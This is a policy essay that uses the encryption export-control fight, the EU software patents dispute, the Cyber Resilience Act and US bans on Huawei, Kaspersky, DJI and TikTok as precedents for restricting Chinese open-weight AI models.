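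In March 1998 technology companies launched the coalition Americans for Computer Privacy. Its members included Microsoft, Intel, Sun and the National Association of Manufacturers, according to InternetNews' *Ad Campaign Launched To Fight Encryption Limits*. By October it had more than 100 companies and 40 associations, and Americans for Computer Privacy (1998) listed finance, manufacturing and transport among the industries they represented. Business users outside the technology industry seem to have been better represented in the coalition than among the signatories of the 2026 letter, perhaps because the coalition included associations.

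Civil-liberties groups made the public argument, like the Baptists in Yandle's theory. Three of them welcomed the new coalition in an open letter but wanted a "complete and unrestricted repeal" of the controls, according to EFF's *Civil Liberties Community Welcomes* (1998). Companies could accept less than full repeal if they could sell their products.

The administration made several offers that might have divided the coalition. In 1996 it promised two years of easier exports for products with 56-bit keys if their makers developed a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In September 1998 it dropped that condition and eased exports for banking and health records. This gave banks less reason to complain, but weeks later Americans for Computer Privacy still listed financial services among its members and was asking Congress for more. So partial exemptions don't always break up a coalition,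 though the membership list doesn't show how hard the banks were still working for this one.

The limit on key length was a kind of capability threshold, and it soon became outdated. A 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to break than a 40-bit one, but by 1998 customers around the world wanted 128 bits. They had no reason to accept less, because strong encryption seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak encryption. This objection to thresholds is weaker for AI, because smaller models are cheaper to run, which gives customers a reason to accept them.

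### Source code in court

Programmers challenged the export controls as limits on free speech. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a book on cryptography and a floppy disk containing the book's code. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program online, did better. In May 1999 a divided federal appeals panel held that applying the controls to source code violated the First Amendment, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). Less than five months later, the full court voted to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The government then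 relaxed its rules and persuaded the court there was nothing left to decide.

That spared the government a possible defeat in the Supreme Court. The leading precedent instead came from *Junger v. Daley*, in which another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer programs as speech, according to LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*.

### Why the government gave way

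A bill to lift most of the controls eventually had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives. That was a majority, but with every member voting, it would have taken 290 votes to override the veto President Clinton had promised. In 1999 the bill passed five committees and was heading for the House floor when, on 16 September, the administration announced that it would remove almost all limits on retail encryption products. Diffie and Landau point out that by changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have reduced its control over them.

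Pressure from Congress, which the coalition had encouraged, probably affected the timing. But the controls were also becoming less effective. A George Washington University study found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, so an American company could lose a sale and the customer could still get encryption elsewhere. The Economic Strategy Institute had projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but that range is so wide that it is better evidence of what the lobbyists were arguing than of the real cost.

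The government had other reasons to relent. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies could profitably include strong encryption. Vice President Al Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Diffie and Landau emphasize the internet most, because it made encryption necessary for commerce and made information harder to control. They worked for Sun, a member of the coalition, so they had little reason to play down the coalition's lobbying.

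### What survived the relaxation

The rules of January 2000, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), treated published code more generously than commercial products.

| Product | Main condition for export |
|---|---|
| Published source code that businesses could use without paying a royalty | Send the government a copy or the web address; no review |
| Retail products | Pass a technical review, then sell to almost any customer |
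| Most other commercial products | Pass a technical review; get a licence for sales to foreign governments |

Companies still had to report some exports and could not sell to seven states, including Iran and North Korea. But a programmer who posted free source code did not have to screen downloads. Posting it where someone in Iran might find it did not count as knowingly exporting it there. In October the government extended the exemption to free, ready-to-run programs made from such code (Federal Register, 2000). Programs sold for a fee came under a separate provision.

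These conditions eased slowly, which shows that a coalition of this kind can win its main point and still leave its members with 20 years of paperwork. A rule from the renamed export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), kept the notices, reviews and reports. The bureau's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed published ready-to-run programs from the export regulations, since anyone could already download them. Its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) finally ended the notices for published source code, but only for standard forms of encryption.

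The relaxation also survived the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few weeks later, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he soon dropped the idea. There was no evidence that encryption had helped the attackers, so the relaxed rules faced an easier test than open-weight AI would face after an attack that investigators had traced to a downloaded model. By 2014 officials were again seeking access to encrypted phones, but banks, shops and medical services had come to rely on strong encryption, which is a clear case of policy feedback.

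### The software patents directive

Large technology companies led the campaign against the encryption controls. In Europe's dispute over software patents, many of them opposed small software firms and open-source developers.

Copyright protects a program's code as written, but a patent covers the underlying invention, so a patent holder can sue someone who wrote different code and had never heard of the patent. The European Patent Convention of 1973 excludes computer programs "as such" from patentability, but by 2002 the European Patent Office was granting patents fairly liberally on inventions that used software. That year the European Commission proposed a directive to harmonise practice across the EU, promising that nothing new would become patentable.

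Small firms feared the legal costs, and many said copyright already protected their work. Open-source developers also worried that patent holders could read their code and look for infringements. Large firms argued that patents would encourage research and protect European inventions from American competitors.

The opponents organised early. The Commission's consultation drew 1,450 responses in two months, and 91 percent of them rejected software patents, according to Leifeld and Haunss in *Political discourse networks and the conflict over software patents in Europe*. The Commission went ahead despite these responses and a petition that more than 90,000 individuals and firms had signed by the end of 2001.

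Parliament voted in 2003 to exclude pure software, but the Council of Ministers removed almost all of its amendments. Michel Rocard, the former French prime minister who was guiding the directive through Parliament, then proposed 256 amendments to narrow it again. Two days before the final vote, the chief executives of Alcatel, Ericsson, Nokia, Philips and Siemens urged European leaders to reject the amendments, according to Pinsent Masons' *Patents directive killed by European Parliament*.

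On 6 July 2005 Parliament rejected the whole directive by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions. DW's *EU Parliament Rejects Software Patent Bill* (2005) reported that Parliament had never before rejected a text at this stage without trying to reach a compromise. The margin overstates the opponents' strength. According to the European Parliament's *Patent law* (2005), Rocard said that members were evenly split on the issue and that every political group preferred rejection to the risk of a result it could not accept.

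The two sides' preferences explain how an even split produced such a lopsided vote:

| Preference | Small firms and open-source groups | Many large patent holders |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Directive with Rocard's amendments | Council's version |
| Middle | No directive | No directive |
| Worst | Council's version | Directive with Rocard's amendments |

Neither side could be sure of winning, so each could accept rejection of the directive as its middle option. EICTA, a trade association whose members included Microsoft and IBM, called the rejection "a wise decision" because it avoided a narrower patent law. Members of Parliament also felt what Rocard described as "collective anger" at how the Commission and Council had handled the directive, according to Managing IP's *EU software patent law ambitions finally over*.

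Researchers who have studied the dispute give more credit to the campaign. Haunss and Kohlmorgen note in *Conflicts About Intellectual Property Claims* that most research on interest groups would have predicted an easy win for the software patent directive, because its supporters had far more money and better access. They compare it with a directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, which Parliament passed in March 2004 by 330 votes to 150 despite opposition from some large companies. They think the way the groups worked together helps explain the different results.

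Leifeld and Haunss analysed 338 arguments from 124 newspaper articles in four countries. They found that opponents of software patents had a more coherent case than supporters and dominated the main economic arguments. This could explain how poorly funded groups won over half of Parliament. It explains less about the final vote, because several large companies had also come to prefer rejection, and newspapers rarely report private letters and meetings.

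Both sides wanted to speak for small businesses. The campaign group FFII accused EICTA of sending companies with close ties to its large members to lobby as small firms. According to FFII's *EICTA sends Microsoft to represent SMEs on software patents in EP* (2005), the chairman of one of these companies, PremiTech, was a Microsoft vice-president. FFII was not neutral, but its complaint is a reason to check who funds or owns the start-ups that speak for either side on AI.

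The Commission stood by a promise not to propose another directive, as eWeek's *EU Rejects Controversial Software Patents Proposal* (2005) reported, and none has followed. But the Patent Office kept granting patents on inventions that use software, so small firms had stopped a law they feared without getting the protection they wanted. Since 2023, a new Unified Patent Court has also been able to rule on the Office's patents for most EU countries, which provides some of the harmonisation the directive was meant to bring.

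### The Cyber Resilience Act

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed security rules for almost every product containing software, from thermostats to accounting programs. Under the resulting Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must sell its product without known exploitable flaws and normally provide security updates for at least five years. It must also list the product's software components and alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

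Most of these products contain open-source code that the manufacturer didn't write. The Commission's proposal exempted open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, but "commercial" was meant broadly, and charging for technical support could be enough to qualify. A programmer who took one support contract might have become legally responsible for code that thousands of companies used for free.

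Open-source foundations, the nonprofits that maintain widely used programs, led the objections. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, the Open Source Initiative and others complained in an open letter that legislators had not consulted them enough. The Python Software Foundation warned that it might become liable for companies' products that contained its code.

Companies that sold products built on open-source code had mixed interests. If the law made the code's authors responsible, the companies could share the burden with them. But an unpaid author could respond by abandoning the code, leaving the companies to maintain or replace it themselves.

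The final law, which took effect in December 2024, largely met the foundations' objections. It also created a category, the open-source steward, for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but don't sell it as manufacturers.

| Role | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who doesn't make money from the software | A volunteer who maintains a small program | None |
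| Steward | A foundation that supports the program | Have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some flaws; no fines |
| Manufacturer | A company that sells a thermostat containing the program | All the security duties for the whole product |

The thermostat maker must check the open-source components it uses, and it cannot blame a volunteer if one is insecure. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. This partly addresses the free-riding that Olson described, because companies that use shared code must contribute some of the repairs.

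The foundations changed who would carry the law's duties, and the companies that sold products kept most of them. Most of the foundations had not tried to stop the law, and it passed. Manufacturers got three years to prepare for the main requirements instead of the two the Commission had proposed. Under the Act's timetable, reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and the rest will apply from 11 December 2027. It is too early to know whether the exemption would survive a disastrous flaw in an exempt program.

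A similar arrangement for AI would put light duties on model libraries and nonprofit developers, and heavier ones on businesses that sell products containing open models. Downstream users might accept this if they would otherwise lose the models. But the Act's exemption was designed largely for volunteers and nonprofits, whereas companies such as Alibaba and Nvidia develop many of the leading open-weight models. Exempting them would spare businesses that have the resources to meet heavier duties.

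### Can anyone inspect or patch a model?

Published code is as permanent as published weights, although people who doubt the comparison with software often point out that developers cannot recall weights. Zimmermann couldn't recall PGP, which reached users abroad even though people had uploaded it only to American sites. The important difference between code and weights is who wants the correction.

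A flaw in a web server mainly endangers the company running it and its customers, so the company has a reason to install the patch. A model that can help someone design a biological weapon endangers other people, and an attacker will keep the old version. The comparison with software works better for ordinary faults, since a business whose support assistant misreads refund requests will gladly replace the model with an improved one.

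Encryption is therefore a closer precedent for open-weight models than most software is. Criminals using PGP did not want to install a version that let police read their messages, and the US government eventually accepted that risk. But police could still question witnesses or trace who had called whom. A comparable fallback is harder to name once someone has learned the missing step in making a weapon from a model.

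Weights are also harder to inspect than source code. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and often change it without affecting much else, but no one can read a model's weights in that way. Testers can measure what the model does, but they may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Retraining the model to remove one fault can also cause another.

Defenders of the comparison reply that open weights allow more scrutiny than a closed model, and that software isn't always well inspected either. In 2015 researchers found that many phones and websites still accepted weak encryption dating from the 1990s export rules, which let attackers read supposedly secure traffic. The weakness had gone largely unnoticed for more than a decade, even though some of the affected software was open source.

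This is a good reply to someone who would trust a closed model more, but it does not prove that a particular open model is safe. A company can test Qwen thoroughly for a hidden flaw and still be less certain than it would be after reviewing a short program.

Open-source users can also keep developing a program after its original developer leaves, because the code is all they need, but a business that uses Qwen still relies on Alibaba for a much better version. The comparison is closer for the few models whose developers publish their data and training code, although training a successor would still be expensive. Defenders of the comparison can fairly answer that large software projects depend on corporate money too.

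The constitutional argument might not carry over to weights. In 1994, John Gilmore, a founder of the digital-rights group EFF, described a continuum from a book about cryptography, through source code, to a machine that only encodes and decodes. Weights are closer to the machine end than source code is, because people cannot read them as an explanation of anything. A court could still protect their publication, but *Junger v. Daley* doesn't settle the question.

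### Selling encryption and buying models

Even if weights were just like software, the coalition defending them would be weaker than the one that defended encryption. Few American companies profited from the encryption controls, so Microsoft, Intel and Sun could campaign together. But developers of closed models could profit from restrictions on open weights.

One of the old arguments about encryption does apply to Chinese models. Alan Davidson, a lawyer at a civil-liberties group, told Congress that criminals already had strong encryption, while law-abiding people lacked it in ordinary products. Amodei's objection to banning business use of Chinese models is similar.

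But foreign competition, which helped the case for lifting encryption controls in 1999, now helps the case for restriction. American companies were then losing sales to foreign encryption products, whereas in 2026 officials want to restrict the foreign products themselves. American companies still benefit when Chinese models are left unrestricted, but by buying more cheaply rather than selling more abroad. A slightly higher computing bill, spread over thousands of businesses, is harder to show to a member of Congress than a lost export order.

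## Bans on foreign technology that businesses already used

The coalitions in the encryption, patent and Cyber Resilience Act disputes all got much of what they wanted, so those disputes may make business opposition look stronger than it usually is. In four other cases, the US government restricted foreign technology on security grounds even though many American businesses relied on it: network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, Kaspersky's antivirus software, DJI's drones and the video app TikTok. The businesses didn't prevent any of these restrictions, but some got money or extra time.

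### Huawei, ZTE and the rural carriers

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE directly threatened American networks. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese AI, phone carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. A carrier that bought more expensive equipment would have paid the whole extra cost itself, even though the rest of the country would have shared the security benefit.

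The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks and radio equipment, began considering restrictions in 2018. The Rural Wireless Association told the FCC that about a quarter of its members used Huawei or ZTE equipment, and that replacing it would cost them $800 million to $1 billion. In 2019 FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks held a workshop on the problem called "Find It, Fix It, Fund It" (*Commissioner Starks Statement Applauding Rip and Replace Appropriation*). A 2020 law then stopped carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on the equipment and created a fund to pay for replacing it.

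Congress put $1.9 billion into the fund, less than 40 percent of the carriers' approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The shortfall lasted four years, until December 2024, when Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026), the FCC repaid the loan in 2026 after an auction of radio frequencies drew $3.572 billion in winning bids.

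Carriers with two million customers or fewer eventually received funding for all their approved costs. Level 3 Communications, which was outside that group, received 29.79 percent of its approved costs. This fits Stigler's observation that political decisions tend to favour small firms.

Even with full funding, the work was slow. Most carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish, but by mid-June carriers had completed only 53 of 126 projects, up from 13 in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). About 35 percent of those still reporting had trouble getting replacement equipment, and about 15 percent were short of workers. The often-quoted $5 billion is a budget rather than the final cost, and the FCC had approved only $1.49 billion in claims by late May.

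The carriers clearly got compensation because they depended on the equipment. Their dependence probably also delayed the law, since an unfunded order to remove the equipment could have cut off phone service in remote areas. But it can't explain the whole eight-year delay, because officials could have banned new purchases at any time without affecting equipment already installed.

### Kaspersky's seven years between bans

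In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Congress added a government-wide ban that December, but private companies could still buy the software. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky from selling antivirus or cybersecurity products to anyone in the United States (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024).

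The government needed a new legal power to turn the procurement ban into a general one, and it created that power in 2019 with an executive order on the supply chain for information technology. The Justice Department referred Kaspersky to the Commerce Department in August 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The law firm Covington (2024) says the resulting ban followed a years-long investigation and was the first under this power. Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, which made a Russian supplier harder to defend.

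Officials considered using the same power against Chinese AI models in 2025. Such a ban might take years, judging by the length of the Kaspersky investigation, although officials now have that case as an example to follow.

American customers don't seem to have formed any large coalition to defend Kaspersky. Many could install a competitor's program in an afternoon, so they had little reason to fight the ban. The Commerce Department did not penalise anyone for continuing to use a copy they already had, but Kaspersky had to stop providing updates on 29 September 2024. Antivirus software needs frequent updates to recognise new threats, so the remaining copies soon became much less useful.

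### DJI's drones

In 2017, the US Army told its units to stop using drones from the Chinese company DJI. Police departments, farmers, builders, surveyors and utilities kept buying them. Techdirt's *The Trump FCC’s Chinese Drone Ban* (2026) puts the market share of DJI and similar makers at 70 percent.

In 2024 the House passed a bill requiring the FCC to block sales of DJI products. The bill failed in the Senate, but its main provisions became part of the 2025 defence act, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Under the act, the FCC had to restrict DJI's products unless a national security agency cleared them within a year. Official inaction would therefore have led to a restriction, although it usually helps defenders of an existing policy.

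On 22 December 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of security risks. New models of listed equipment can't get the FCC approval required for sale. The rule didn't affect models that already had approval, and owners could keep flying their drones. The FCC later exempted several categories, including toy drones.

In July 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed stopping imports and sales of many approved drone models too. The proposal would classify a drone as "military-grade" if, for example, it had a thermal camera, mapped terrain with a laser or could spray pesticide. In *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban*, Timm (2026) objects that rescuers, firefighters and building inspectors rely on thermal cameras.

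The proposal drew nearly 4,000 comments, according to DroneDJ, and 98.6 percent of respondents opposed it, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*. DJI had directed customers to the Drone Advocacy Alliance, which offered a step-by-step guide to filing a comment, DroneXL (2026) reported. DJI also sponsors the alliance, according to AgFunderNews' *New FCC proposal could ‘retroactively ban’ some existing ag spray drones*. Many farmers and police officers had real reasons to object, but the total doesn't show how many would have commented without DJI's help.

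On 1 December, Timm still described the rules as proposed. The comments may have made the FCC hesitate, or it may just have needed time to read them.

The FCC expects the economic harm to be small because American companies already make many of the more advanced drones. It also notes that these companies have raised billions of dollars since the December 2025 restriction. That investment gives them a reason to defend the policy, much as American developers of open models might defend a ban on Chinese ones. But Skydio, DJI's main American competitor, would not fully endorse the July proposal, according to TechRadar, perhaps because American drones can contain foreign parts.

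DJI can also defend itself in court. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reported that in August 2026 an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider whether DJI belonged on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon cannot sign contracts with companies on the list, and in 2027 it will also have to stop buying their products through third parties.

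### TikTok's unenforced ban

Congress banned TikTok from federal devices in December 2022. In April 2024 it passed a wider law that prohibited companies from distributing, maintaining or updating the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. TikTok said the law would devastate seven million American businesses, but the company's figure doesn't show how many of them got much of their income through the app.

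In March 2024 TikTok used its app to urge users to call Congress, and many did. A House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to 0.

The law took effect on 19 January 2025, after the Supreme Court upheld it. President Trump paused enforcement for 75 days and had the attorney general promise in letters not to prosecute companies that let TikTok back online, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of his administration. He extended the pause until ByteDance completed a deal in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of a new American joint venture, and Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX took 15 percent each. Fortune (2026) noted that TikTok had earlier offered to store data domestically, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code; the deal differed from that offer mainly in changing who owned the business.

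Small businesses may have helped save TikTok, but there is little evidence that they were decisive. In his order approving the deal, Trump referred to "the millions of Americans who enjoy TikTok every day", most of whom were viewers. The result fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the president's position matters more than other factors. Businesses that use Chinese AI models couldn't count on similar public support, because few of Airbnb's guests know that Qwen may be answering their questions.

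The TikTok ban on government devices also became narrower. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the ban did not cover the joint venture's version of the app, so agencies could let their employees install it again.

### What dependence won in each case

| | Huawei and ZTE | Kaspersky | DJI | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
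| Dependent businesses | Mostly small rural carriers; 126 projects in the main funding group | No reliable count | Farms, builders, surveyors and utilities; no reliable count | Seven million of all sizes, by TikTok's own figure |
| Substitutes | Available, but more expensive and slow to install | Many, and quick to install | Some American models, but few as cheap | Other apps, though followers don't move automatically |
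| Time from early warning to wider rule | 8 years (2012–2020) | Almost 7 years (2017–2024) | 8 years (2017–2025) | About 4 years (2020–2024) |
| Federal compensation for users | Up to $4.98 billion | None | None | None |
| Enforcement | Carriers were still replacing equipment in 2026 | Sales and updates ended in 2024 | New models blocked; existing drones can still fly | Suspended for a year, then a change of ownership |

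In all four cases, the government restricted its own use of the product before it adopted the wider rule. This should worry businesses that see the current bills on Chinese AI models as a problem only for federal contractors. But these cases are well known partly because the restrictions spread, so they don't show that every procurement ban does.

The long delays don't prove that users had influence either. Kaspersky's customers seem to have done little to defend the company, yet they kept access for almost as long as the rural carriers did. Officials may have been slow, lacked a suitable legal power or had other priorities.

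Like DJI's drones, Chinese open-weight models are cheap and capable, and businesses in many industries use them. A business that uses one for routine work may be able to replace it almost as easily as it could replace Kaspersky's software. A model deep inside a larger system is harder to replace, more like a carrier's network equipment, as DoorDash's estimate of up to six months suggests. Congress could restrict a Chinese model without pursuing each user. The TikTok law put the duties on app stores and hosting companies, and a similar law for AI could put them on model libraries and hosts.

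Compensation on the scale of the Huawei programme is unlikely. The FCC had received 57,743 claims under that programme by late May 2026, but it already regulated the carriers, and its reviewers could check claims against a catalogue of typical prices. Nobody has a list of businesses that use Qwen, and much of their switching cost would be engineers' time. Officials would struggle to tell whether a company had spent a month replacing Qwen or improving its product. The carriers could also warn that whole communities might lose phone service, whereas most businesses that use AI could warn only of higher costs or a worse product.

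### How a downloaded model differs from equipment or an app

A ban on new sales gradually removes drones from use, because they crash, wear out and need new batteries. Saved copies of a model don't wear out, so a government that wanted to end its use would have to ban that use directly. Most of the rules against the other four products did not ban use.

Advance notice would also make a ban on downloads less effective. In July 2026 the FCC stopped imports and sales of older approved equipment from Huawei, ZTE and others only ten days after publishing the order. It feared that a longer delay would encourage importers to rush more equipment into the country. Downloading a model takes much less than ten days, so even ten days' notice would give every interested company time to save a copy.

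One security argument for the earlier bans applies less to open models. Lawmakers worried that TikTok could pass Americans' data to the Chinese government. A company can run an open model on its own servers without sending anything to the developer, though the model could still have a hidden flaw or help an attacker.

A ban on foreign open models would also be harder to enforce than a ban on drones. The FCC suspects that companies are selling old DJI products in new casings under other names, according to Engadget's *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*. Investigators can open a drone and examine its parts, but they would have less evidence to identify a model that someone has renamed, fine-tuned and merged with others. Each new version can also spread without a factory or a shipment that customs officers could inspect.

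The government has also treated retraining in opposite ways. The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that ByteDance had not "developed" the new version of TikTok, partly because the joint venture was retraining the app's recommendation algorithm on American users' data. An American company that had fine-tuned Qwen on its own customers' data could make a similar argument, but section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would still cover its model, however much work it had done.
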